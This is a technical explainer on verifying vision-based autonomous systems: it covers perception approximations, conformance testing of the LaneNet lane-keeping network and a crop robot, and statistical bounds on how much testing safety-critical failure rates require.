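# Checking approximated perception components against the actual neural network: tests, simulation and statistical safety guarantees

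## What is an approximated perception component, and what must be checked about it?

Many automated cars, aircraft and robots find their position with a perception component, which consists of a camera or a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and a neural network. The network reduces the sensor's output to a few numbers, called the percept, such as the distance to the centre of the lane. Engineers who want to prove that such a machine stays safe have mature methods for the steering software and the mechanics, but not for the perception component. A common workaround is to replace the component in the analysis with a much simpler description, called its approximation, prove the machine safe with that approximation, and then test how well it matches the real component. The proof applies to the actual machine only as far as the two match.

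### A car that keeps its lane by camera

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, work with a simulated electric car that follows its lane by camera. The state x is the car's position and heading. The environment e is everything else that changes the picture, such as the light, the road surface and the style of the lane markings. The camera is a function s, so the image is s(x, e). A published lane-detection network, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels and marks the pixels that belong to lane lines; further code fits curves to them and converts the result to a bird's-eye view. All of this processing is the function h. Its output is the percept z = h(s(x, e)), which consists of the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between car and lane. A controller g turns the percept into a steering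 angle, and the dynamics f give the car's next state. One time step is then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

The controller steers by ψ + arctan(K·d/v), up to a mechanical limit, where v is the speed (2.8 metres per second here) and K is a tuning constant (0.45). A car that runs parallel to the lane but half a metre off centre therefore steers about 4.6 degrees back towards the middle, and in one time step of a tenth of a second it moves roughly two centimetres sideways. The camera then takes its next image from the new position, which closes the loop, so an error in one percept changes the steering and, through it, the next image. If the percept had the wrong sign, the car would move those two centimetres outwards, and the network would next have to interpret a view from slightly nearer the edge.

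The lane is four metres wide, so the unsafe states are those more than two metres from its centre. A run is the sequence of states the car passes through. The safety claim is that no run reaches an unsafe state if it starts in a stated set of states and the environment is within a stated range. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in cars already on the road have much the same structure.

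### Why nobody proves the network itself correct

The property to prove is easy to state for the whole car (it stays in the lane) but hard to state for the network. A correct h would return the true d and ψ for every image of a road, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels are images of a road from half a metre left of centre. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes specifying perception through simulators, notes that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and one cannot describe which. An image of LaneNet's size holds 393,216 numbers between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has about 947,000 digits.

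Defining an object by its parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of these is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. More careful engineering would not fix this. Engineers use neural networks for perception precisely because the networks need no explicit specification, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes.

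A yearly competition tests software that proves properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks with networks of up to 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer excludes a network from the competition. The properties are narrow, though. In most of the image benchmarks, the task is to determine whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of one picture varies slightly. The object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down network on images of 52 by 52 pixels. In a benchmark about camera motion, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

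Small pixel changes are also a poor model of how a camera's view changes as a car moves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight turn of the camera can alter every pixel, and that a pixel-by-pixel bound wide enough to include this would be too loose to prove anything. Their method instead bounds the image using the geometry of the objects in it. They demonstrate it on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which are textbook control tasks with simple computer-drawn images.

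Then there is the camera. To prove something about h(s(x, e)) one needs a formula for s as well, and the influence of light, weather and paint on an image has none. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor. Others replace it with something that does have a formula:

- Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train an image generator to stand in for the camera. On an emergency-braking benchmark with colour images they settle over 80% of the state space, where nobody had reported a verification result before. They also state the limit: the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the generator is faithful.
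- Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on every image a camera could take while it moves through a continuous range of positions. The scene is a digital reconstruction, so the bounds cover the reconstruction and not the street.

The one exception is when the machine looks at an object whose exact shape is known, because geometry can then serve as the specification. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, take an image of such a target, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings, and compute a region guaranteed to contain the camera's true position if image noise stays within stated limits. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) likewise derives a certified error bound for a fully visible target of known geometry. Ordinary roads, with features like worn lane paint under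 tree shadows, lack such exact geometry, so engineers use an approximation for them.

### Two forms of approximation

In its first form, the approximation M maps each true state x to a set M(x) of all the percepts that might result. M doesn't take the environment as an input, so the set has to be wide enough to cover every lighting condition and road surface in the stated range. The simplest choice is the true value plus or minus a fixed error. If the allowed error is ten centimetres and a car is half a metre off centre, the perceived distance might be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 metres. According to Mitra and colleagues, a fixed margin works where conditions stay fairly constant but becomes too restrictive as they vary more. Researchers therefore let the centre and width of the set change with the state. This suits the problem because an error that is harmless in the middle of the lane can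 be dangerous near the edge.

The second form is a table of probabilities. Divide the lane into left, centre and right, and for each true position give the probability of each answer (the figures here are invented):

| True position | Percept "left" | Percept "centre" | Percept "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| centre | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| right | 0.5% | 2.5% | 97% |

Researchers fill in such a table by counting a network's right and wrong answers on labelled images, then combine it with the controller and dynamics to calculate the probability of leaving the lane. This form suits models that treat the environment as random. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for example, models e as a new random draw from an unknown distribution at every step. A table can record that the network confuses left with right with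 probability 0.5%, but a set can only include or exclude that percept. If the set includes it, the safety proof must hold even if it occurs at every step, and if the set excludes it, the network must never produce it.

### Why a proof about the approximation covers the actual car

The set form supports a strict argument. It rests on conformance, the property that for every state x and every environment e in the stated range,

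h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x).

In words, the actual percept always lies in the set. Now build an approximate system in which the controller may receive any percept from M(x), so that a state has many possible successors:

xₜ₊₁ ∈ { f(xₜ, g(z)) : z ∈ M(xₜ) }.

If the perception component conforms, every run of the actual car is also a run of this approximate system. Hsieh and colleagues derive this from the definition. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run of the actual car in some environment e. The approximate system can start from the same x₀. Suppose it has matched the car's run up to xₜ. The car's percept is then zₜ = h(s(xₜ, e)), and because the component conforms, zₜ is in M(xₜ). The car's next state, f(xₜ, g(zₜ)), is therefore one of the approximate system's possible next states. The approximate system can thus match the run for one more step and, by repetition, for any number of steps. So if no run of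 the approximate system ever reaches an unsafe state, no run of the actual car does either.

Hsieh and colleagues hold e constant during a run, but the argument also works if e changes, for example when clouds pass over halfway along the road, as long as e stays within the stated range.

The actual system may be safe even if the approximate one is not. The approximate system may leave the lane because of a series of percepts that the actual network would never output, so a proof may fail only because M allows too many percepts. A set containing every possible percept would conform trivially, but it would be useless because the controller could then receive any percept.

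In practice the proof usually uses an invariant, which is a set I of states that includes all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave. To prove that the system cannot leave I, it is enough to show that f(x, g(z)) is in I for every x in I and every z in M(x). Using an invariant also reduces the number of states where conformance must be checked. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) requires conformance only for states inside the invariant. This suffices because the car starts there and each conforming percept keeps it there, so the network does not have to be checked on images taken from off the road.

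### One premise to prove, one to test

The argument has two premises. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, keep them strictly apart:

1. The system is safe when M takes the place of the perception component.
2. The actual perception component conforms to M.

The first can be handled by proof with existing verification tools, because M, g and f are all explicit formulas or program code. Hsieh and colleagues even check the controller's C code with M plugged in.

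Astorga and colleagues write that the second premise cannot be formally proved, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true state. A network verifier does not fill this gap, because it needs a condition on the input pixels, whereas M relates the percept to the true state of the car, which the pixels do not include. Three years later, Miao and colleagues still describe conformance as something that researchers validate empirically from input and output data. The verification competition has a benchmark that comes close to a proof of the second premise, in which tools check whether the output of an image-based aircraft-taxiing controller stays within the bounds of a simple linear model. But the benchmark replaces the camera with an image generator that takes four input numbers, so a successful proof applies only to generated images.

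Widening M makes conformance easier to satisfy but safety harder to prove. Conformance is also stricter than safety, because a single percept outside M invalidates the argument at that step, although the car may well recover a tenth of a second later.

### What a test of conformance can deliver

In each test, the tester chooses a state x and an environment, takes the image, runs the network on it, and checks whether the percept lies in M(x). If it does, the test passes. The tester must know the true state, which a simulator provides directly but a real vehicle can measure only with extra instruments. The empirical precision p̂ is the fraction of N tests that pass. It estimates the precision p, the probability that a new test drawn in the same way passes.

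"Drawn in the same way" refers to a sampling distribution, the rule that fixes how often each state and environment turns up. Hsieh and colleagues sample uniformly over simulated positions, road types and two lighting conditions, day and dawn. Precision is defined only relative to this distribution. Suppose a network conforms on every daytime image and on 90% of dawn images. Its precision is 95% if half the tests take place at dawn, but 99.5% if one in twenty does. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because that conclusion requires knowing how the test distribution relates to actual driving conditions.

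The samples must also be independent, meaning that the result of one test carries no information about the result of another beyond what the sampling rule already gives. Video frames are far from independent. Ten minutes of driving at 30 frames a second yields 18,000 images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so one stretch of faded paint can cause hundreds of failures, while a drive on a road without faded paint may show none of them. The 18,000 frames therefore hold far less information than 18,000 independent draws. M must also be final before the test images are drawn, because if engineers fitted it to the same images, a good score would partly reflect the fitting.

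Even with independent samples, p̂ differs from p by luck, and confidence is the measure of that luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.062. If 290 of the 300 percepts fall inside the set, the tester can state with 90% confidence that the precision is at least 90.5%.

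That sentence contains two percentages that describe different things, as does the more usual form, "95% confident that at least 99% of images conform". The 99% means that at most one in a hundred images drawn from the sampling distribution gives a percept outside M. The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a thousand teams each drew their own test images and computed a lower bound by the same rule, on average at least 950 of the bounds would be true. The other bounds would be false because those teams happened to draw too few nonconforming images, and no team could tell from its own data whether its bound was true. The precision itself is fixed, and the uncertainty comes from which images a team happens to draw. The 95% is therefore not the chance that the next image conforms, and neither is the product of the two percentages.

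More data can raise either figure, but it cannot turn "at least 99% of percepts" into "every percept", which the containment argument requires. The lane-keeping car takes a new percept ten times a second. If the images on its drive followed the test distribution and 1% of percepts were non-conforming, the car would get one non-conforming percept every ten seconds on average.

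## How is an approximation compared with the actual network?

Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison for the lane-keeping car in a 2022 paper at EMSOFT, an embedded software conference. They wanted an approximation that makes the car provably safe, is readable by people, and is close to the actual network. They fitted the centre of the set M(x) to data, calculated its size from the safety requirement, and verified the controller's code with M in place. Then they measured how often the network's percepts fall inside the set.

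### The centre comes from data

The study covers cars up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre, with headings up to 15 degrees to either side. Hsieh and colleagues divide this range into cells and give each cell its own simple formula. The coarsest grid, 8×5, has eight strips across the lane, each 0.3 metres wide, and five heading ranges of six degrees each. The 8×10 and 8×20 grids keep the same strips but use heading ranges of 3 and 1.5 degrees.

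Here z* is the true distance and angle, and z is the percept that LaneNet returns. The Gazebo simulator renders the camera images and supplies z* for each one. On a real road, an accurate GPS receiver could provide z*. In every cell, linear regression finds the matrix A and the vector b that bring A·z* + b closest to the network's percepts. If the network underestimated every distance in a cell by ten per cent, the entry of A that scales distance would be 0.9. The approximation can therefore account for systematic errors. LaneNet has such errors, since the average percept in the plotted cells lies to one side of the true value.

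The set is a disc around this centre:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖ ≤ r }.

### The radius comes from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues calculate r from the controller, the dynamics and an invariant. They don't use the scatter of the percepts, so the disc isn't sized to contain a set share of them, such as 95%.

The first invariant requires that the tracking error V = √(d² + ψ²) never grows from one time step to the next, where d is the true distance in metres and ψ is the true angle in radians. A percept is unsafe in a given state if the controller, acting on it, would make V grow. Gurobi, an optimisation program, searches all states in the cell and all possible percepts for the unsafe percept nearest to the disc's centre. The disc's radius r is the distance to that percept minus a small allowance for Gurobi's numerical error. If Gurobi proves that no unsafe percept exists, r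 is infinite and the disc contains every percept.

The disc's radius can be estimated by hand from the paper's constants. When a car runs parallel to the lane half a metre off centre, V grows as soon as the controller steers outwards. The correct percept produces 4.6 degrees of steering towards the middle, so if the perceived distance is right, the perceived angle can be wrong by up to 4.6 degrees (0.08 radians) before the steering changes sign. If the disc is centred on the true value, its radius for this state is about 0.08. At ten centimetres off centre, the margin shrinks to 0.9 degrees, and the whole cell gets the radius of its worst state.

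Because the disc is round and gives a metre of distance error the same weight as a radian of angle error, it also excludes many harmless percepts. For the car half a metre off centre, a radius of 0.08 excludes any distance error above eight centimetres. But if the perceived angle is right, the car steers outwards only if the distance is wrong by more than half a metre. The proof therefore doesn't cover percepts outside M, but they aren't necessarily dangerous.

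The published paper slightly overstates the result of the optimisation when it claims that each disc avoids every percept that would be unsafe in any state of the cell. The optimisation establishes only that the disc for each state x avoids the percepts that are unsafe in x, which is enough for the safety proof. Hsieh (2023) states the claim this way in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that retells the study.

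The training images affect only the position of the disc. If a second network had the same average errors as LaneNet but scattered its percepts ten times as widely, it would get the same discs, and the proof that the car is safe with M would still hold. But M would match that network less well, because many more percepts would fall outside the discs. Hsieh and colleagues have to measure the match because it can fail even when the proof succeeds.

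### Verifying the code

A proof about formulas can miss differences between the formulas and the program that runs in the car. For example, the controller's formula divides by the speed, and programmers use a different arctangent function to avoid a possible division by zero. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also ran CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against stated conditions. They wrote M as a C function that returns an arbitrary percept from the disc for the current cell. For all the approximations, CBMC showed that the controller and the dynamics preserve the invariant for every such percept. Computing the approximations took from four and a half minutes for a grid of 40 cells to 23 minutes for one of 160.

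This check covers one time step from a state inside the grid. If V never grows, a car that starts in the grid stays within 1.23 metres of the lane's centre, and the lane's edge is at two metres. But a constant V doesn't by itself keep the heading within the 15 degrees that the grid covers, because the heading angle could grow as the distance from the centre shrinks. The check applies to a whole run only if each next state also falls in a cell of the grid.

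### Counting the percepts that fall inside

Hsieh and colleagues tested each cell with at least 300 new images, which makes at least 12,000 for the coarsest grid and 48,000 for the finest. They sampled the images uniformly over the positions and headings in the cell and over six environments: two-, four- and six-lane roads, each by day and at dawn. A cell's empirical precision is the share of LaneNet's percepts that lay in the disc.

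Their Proposition 4 is the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, applied to each cell. Its margin of 0.062, for 300 images and 90% confidence, gives these lower limits:

| Percepts inside the disc | Measured share | Precision is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 300 | 100% | 93.8% |
| 289 of 300 | 96.3% | 90.1% |
| 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| 270 of 300 | 90.0% | 83.8% |

The paper's introduction claims a precision of over 90%, with a probability of at least 0.9, for parts of the state space. To support this claim, a cell needs a measured share of a little over 96%, which allows at most eleven misses in 300 images. The results section reports that several cells in the finest grid are above 90%, but this figure is the measured share, and a measured share of exactly 90% supports a precision of only 83.8%. The paper does not report how many cells are above 96%, so it is unclear how many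 support the claim in the introduction.

The confidence also applies to each cell separately. In a grid of 160 cells, a procedure with 90% confidence may produce up to 16 false bounds on average. Allowing each cell only 1/160 of the 10% error probability gives 90% confidence that all 160 bounds hold together, but it raises the margin from 0.062 to 0.111. With that margin, even 300 correct results out of 300 don't support a precision above 90%.

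Averaging over the environments can also hide a weak spot. A cell with 300 images spread over six environments has about 50 from each. If the cell has eleven misses, all on six-lane roads at dawn, the network conforms on only 78% of the images from that environment, but the cell as a whole still passes the 96% mark.

### Results for the car and the crop robot

Hsieh and colleagues present the measured shares as heatmaps, where a darker cell means that a larger share of percepts fell inside that cell's disc. The car has six heatmaps, one for each combination of three grids and two ranges of environments (all three road types, or only the two-lane road).

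Finer grids match the network better because a straight-line fit follows it more closely over a small cell, and because a small cell is more likely to exclude the state that forced a small radius on the larger cell around it. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the percept. One way around this is to divide the range into four quadrants and eight bands of tracking error. When this was tried, the pattern of strong and weak regions stayed the same.

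Restricting the test to two-lane roads also improves the match, because the percepts scatter less and more of them fit in a disc of a given radius. However, the result no longer covers roads with four or six lanes.

The middle of the lane and two opposite corners of the grid remain pale in all six heatmaps. In those corners, the car is far off centre and points further outwards. Hsieh and colleagues describe them as the truly unsafe states, but the paper's equations suggest otherwise. At the extreme corner, 1.2 metres out and pointing 15 degrees outwards, a correct percept brings the car five centimetres closer to the centre and turns it back by four degrees in one step. The perceived angle could be off by about 12 degrees before V grew. If few percepts fall inside a disc that allows this much error, the network is the likelier cause, perhaps because a camera at that position and angle captures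 little of the lane.

The second case study concerns a robot that drives between rows of crops. Its network is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition design, and estimates the same two quantities, the distance from the middle of the row and the heading. The controller and dynamics differ from the car's. The robot hits the plants when it is more than 0.38 metres off centre. Any heading beyond 30 degrees also counts as unsafe, because the network becomes highly inaccurate there and the robot may not recover. The tests used grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells and simulated images of five fields, three with maize and two with tobacco at different stages of growth. Finer grids again gave a better match, and the match was again weakest in the middle and the outward-pointing corners.

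### Why the match is worst in the middle of the lane

The approximation fails where the car is safest because of the invariant. A car that is exactly centred and aligned has zero tracking error, and any steering increases it, so the disc could admit only percepts that produce no steering. When the car is a centimetre off centre, the permitted error in the angle is still below a tenth of a degree. No camera-based network is that accurate, so nearly every percept falls outside the disc. If the network also has a systematic error in that cell, the centre of the disc may be an unsafe percept. M is then empty and the precision is zero by definition. Finer grids can shrink the pale area but never remove it, because some cell always contains the state with zero error.

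An earlier version of the study offers good evidence for this explanation. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, tested the same network with three definitions of the tracking error:

- With the combined error V described above, the pale area is a spot around the origin.
- With the distance from the centre alone, it is a band along the middle of the lane, whatever the heading.
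- With the steering angle that the controller would choose, it is a diagonal band, because the error is zero wherever the car's heading already compensates for its distance from the centre.

The network is the same in all three cases, but the pale area changes with the definition. The crop robot, whose tracking error is of the third kind, also has the diagonal band.

The containment argument fails at every step at which a percept lies outside M. This gap occurs near the centre of the lane, where a lane-keeping car that works well spends most of its time, so the proof establishes little about ordinary driving. The paper argues that the gap matters little because a centred car is in no danger, but that is true only of a single moment.

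Their remedy is a less demanding invariant, which requires only that V stay at or below 1.27, rather than that the error shrink or stay equal at every step. Hsieh explains that the region must contain all the starting states, whose largest error is √(1.2² + (π/12)²), or about 1.23, and exclude all the unsafe states, in which V is more than 2. Any threshold from 1.23 up to just below 2 satisfies both conditions. However, one must first prove that V never grows under perfect perception, since otherwise the region would not be an invariant even without perception errors.

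Under this barrier invariant, a percept is unsafe only if it makes the car leave the region. The car travels 28 centimetres in a time step, so no percept can make it leave from the middle of the lane. The pale cells in the middle of the heatmaps therefore disappear, while the pale corners remain.

The improvement is better evidence about the requirement than about the network. In the middle of the lane, the new invariant would still hold after one step with any percept, even one with the wrong sign. For simplicity, Hsieh solves one optimisation for the whole region instead of one for each cell, so states near the boundary determine the radius and the same radius applies in the middle. The thesis also states that these heatmaps use only the two-lane road, which was the easier of the two test conditions.

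### Fifty paired runs

Each test so far uses a single image. Hsieh and colleagues also simulated driving with the approximation that had the poorest match, the one on the 8×5 grid. They chose 50 random starting positions between 0.6 and 0.9 metres from the lane centre, with headings within three degrees of the lane. From each position, they simulated three seconds of driving three times: once with LaneNet, once with perfect perception, and once with a percept picked at random from M(x) at every step. They compared the mean and standard deviation of the tracking error over the 50 runs.

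The runs with LaneNet and those with the approximation deviated from the runs with perfect perception in a similar way. The tracking errors calculated from the percepts were close in the two sets of runs, and the true tracking errors were closer still. The paper concludes that the system with the approximation closely resembles the actual one on average.

The way the approximation was built almost guarantees this much agreement. The regression placed the centre of each disc at the network's average percept, and random picks from a disc average out to its centre. Two systems whose percepts have the same mean will tend to follow similar average paths, whether or not one system's individual percepts lie in the other's sets. For example, LaneNet's percepts could fall outside the disc at every tenth step, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, and the averages would hardly change.

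Picking percepts at random is also a weak test of the approximation. The safety proof must hold for the worst percept in the disc at every step, and random picks will almost never produce a long series of bad percepts in the same direction. The runs also provide little evidence about the weakest regions, because they start away from the corners and, under perfect perception, the car needs between one and a half and two and a half of its three seconds to reach the two central strips. The paper doesn't report how often LaneNet's percepts left M during the runs or whether any car left the lane. The experiment shows that M is a reasonable model of the network's typical behaviour, which is useful for simulation but is a different property from conformance.

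### What the measured share says about safety

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety because the test distribution may not match actual driving. Low precision can also result from a strict requirement rather than a bad network. In their heatmaps for the first invariant, precision is close to zero for a centred car, which is in no danger.

The paper's warning is right, but its introduction wrongly infers that the whole system is safe in the well-matched cells from the claim that M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" of the perception component there. An exact abstraction would have to contain every percept, whereas a precision of 90% allows one in ten to fall outside it.

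Miao and colleagues, from the same research group, found that a similar match rate was not enough to ensure safety. For a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, they learned an approximation in the reverse direction, from each percept to a set of possible true states. On data from scenarios outside the training set, the learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They then used these sets to correct the controller's input in 45 scenarios, most of them in fog or rain, in which the uncorrected car had left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. Their theorem would have guaranteed safety in all 45 if the sets had always contained the true state. Twelve remained unsafe, and their logs contained true states outside the sets. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

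### Does the method lack a coverage bound?

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, object that the study relies on empirical precision "without formal coverage bounds" and lacks guarantees that connect perception errors to safety. A coverage bound is a guaranteed minimum probability that a set contains the value it is meant to contain.

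The first half of the objection does not hold for the published paper, because Proposition 4 is a formal coverage bound. For each cell, it gives a minimum probability, at a stated confidence, that the percept lies in the disc. The bound is loose and holds only for the test distribution. The objection does apply to the 2021 preprint, in which Hsieh and colleagues reported the measured share but no bound. The objection may come from confusing the two versions, since the later paper's reference list gives the published study's identifier with the year 2021.

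Coverage plays a different role in the two approaches. Scarbro and colleagues choose the coverage in advance and use conformal prediction, which sizes the sets from past errors, to reach it. They then determine how much the machine can still do safely. Hsieh and colleagues first ensure that the sets are safe, then measure their coverage. In a difficult cell, the first method returns wide sets that may leave no safe action, while the second returns a small disc with low coverage.

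The second half of the objection is correct, because nothing in the study turns a precision of 90% in each cell into a probability that the car stays in its lane. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* makes a similar criticism of perception contracts, calling their guarantees probabilistic and non-compositional, meaning that guarantees for the parts do not combine into a guarantee for the whole system. This is true of the statistics in the study by Hsieh and colleagues, but not of the proof, which combines M, the controller and the dynamics. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the running system to future work. Their coverage guarantee holds for images drawn like the calibration data, but a machine that acts on the new sets visits different states, so its camera records different images.

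## How many tests does a guarantee need, and can testing reach very rare failures?

The lane-keeping study used about 300 images per cell and bounded each cell's precision with Hoeffding's inequality. When failures are rare, that inequality gives a much looser bound than the data allow. A sharper inequality gives a much tighter bound from the same images, but it still needs an enormous number of tests to reach the failure rates that engineers require of cars and aircraft.

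### Three bounds on a failure rate

Call a test a failure if the percept lies outside M. The failure rate q is then one minus the precision. Suppose that k of N independent tests fail and that the tester accepts a probability δ of stating a false bound. In terms of failures, the Hoeffding bound is

q ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

The margin doesn't depend on k, so it has to be wide enough for a failure rate of 50%, at which the share of failures varies most from one set of tests to the next. For 300 tests, the standard deviation of that share is 2.9 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but 0.4 points if it is 0.5%. The margin is therefore wider than necessary when a tester sees few failures.

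The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every possible number of failures. The bound is the failure rate q at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ.

At any higher rate, a result this good would be less likely still. A computer solves the equation for q, but if no test fails, only the term for i = 0 remains and the solution is short:

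q = 1 − δ^(1/N).

This zero-failure bound is close to ln(1/δ)/N, or about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 300 images and 90% confidence, it is 0.76%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of testing 300 images without a failure would be below 10%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 6.2% from the same results.

| Failures in 300 tests | Hoeffding, 90% confidence | Clopper-Pearson, 90% confidence |
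|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 11 | 9.9% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 16.2% | 12.6% |

With the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, a cell in the lane-keeping results can have 22 misses and still support a precision above 90%, compared with 11 under Hoeffding's bound. A measured precision of about 93% is therefore enough. Running four times as many tests without a failure halves Hoeffding's margin but cuts the zero-failure bound to a quarter. Showing with 90% confidence that at most 1% of images fail takes 11,513 failure-free tests with Hoeffding's bound and 230 with the zero-failure bound.

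The exact bound also improves the joint claim for all 160 cells. Each cell gets δ = 0.1/160. By the union bound, the probability that the bound fails in at least one cell is at most the sum of these values, 0.1, even if errors in different cells are related. With 300 failure-free images per cell, the exact bound limits the failure rate in each cell to 2.4%, compared with 11.1% for Hoeffding's bound. Every cell can have misses on up to 14 of its 300 images and still support a precision above 90%.

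A guarantee that covers all cells at once needs relatively few extra images per cell, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 230 failure-free images for a single cell, and 735 per cell for the bound to hold in all 160 cells simultaneously.

All of these bounds assume that the tester fixes N in advance and tests once. Suppose a network has a true failure rate of 0.76%, which gives it a 10% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If its engineers retrain it and test it on new images after each failed attempt, but the retraining leaves the failure rate unchanged, they have a 65% chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts. If they report only the clean result, their claim of 90% confidence is unjustified.

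### One in a million

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million test images with no failures (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁶)). If one image fails, the number rises to 4.7 million. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion. To be likely to pass, a component must have a failure rate well below the bound. If its rate is exactly one in a million, it fails the three-million-image test 95% of the time, and if its rate is ten times lower, it still fails about one time in four.

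Three million images spread over the whole grid bound only the average failure rate. A cell that receives 1/160 of the images could have a failure rate of 160 in a million without breaking that bound. To bound the failure rate at one in a million in every cell at once, the tester needs about eight million images per cell, or 1.3 billion in total.

A car with a camera running at 30 frames a second records three million frames in less than 28 hours, but this can't establish a one-in-a-million failure rate because neighbouring frames aren't independent. Suppose that conditions change completely every ten seconds and that the 300 frames in each interval all pass or all fail together. The 28 hours then contain 10,000 independent tests, which support a bound of three in ten thousand. Reaching one in a million would take almost a year of nonstop driving. Real conditions such as rain, low sun or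 a dirty lens last much longer than ten seconds, so the true number of independent tests is even smaller.

A simulator can easily produce independent test images, because it can draw a new position and a new environment for each one. Hsieh and colleagues drew from only six environments, though, and a million more images from those six would provide no information about a seventh.

### What safety engineering asks for

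The most frequently quoted requirement in aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also cite a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours.

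In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system whose allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. They assumed a constant failure rate and tests at the speed of real operation. A system that just meets the requirement then fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel reduces the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a useful estimate. If the software receives ten inputs a second, the requirement corresponds to a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

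Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to miles driven. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of automated cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, so the car and its surroundings must not change during the test. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are much more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles are enough to test a claim about them.

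These rates are per hour or per mile, but conformance tests are counted in images. The next table converts the rates to rates per image, assuming a camera that delivers ten images a second and a car travelling at 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock use.

| Claim | Failure rate per image | Failure-free independent tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of 99% | 10⁻² | 299 |
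| One in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Deaths no more frequent than with human drivers | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² | 400 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 quadrillion |

In the last two rows, every non-conforming percept counts as a fatal accident. That is far too pessimistic for a car that usually recovers, but anyone who assumes fewer fatal accidents has to show how often the car recovers.

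Butler and Finelli found that testing faster than real time helps only systems with slow inputs, which excludes flight controllers. However, their calculation compares one test bench with one aircraft, and a simulation can run on many computers at once. With enough computers to produce ten million images a second, simulating 1.1 quadrillion images would take three and a half years. The result would then apply to the simulated runway. If a difference between the simulated and real runways made the network fail on one image in a trillion, that difference alone would cause failures at more than 300 times the permitted rate.

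Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian method, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. They derive that, if the tester starts with no particular belief, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of observation. They attribute this limit to a lack of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix.

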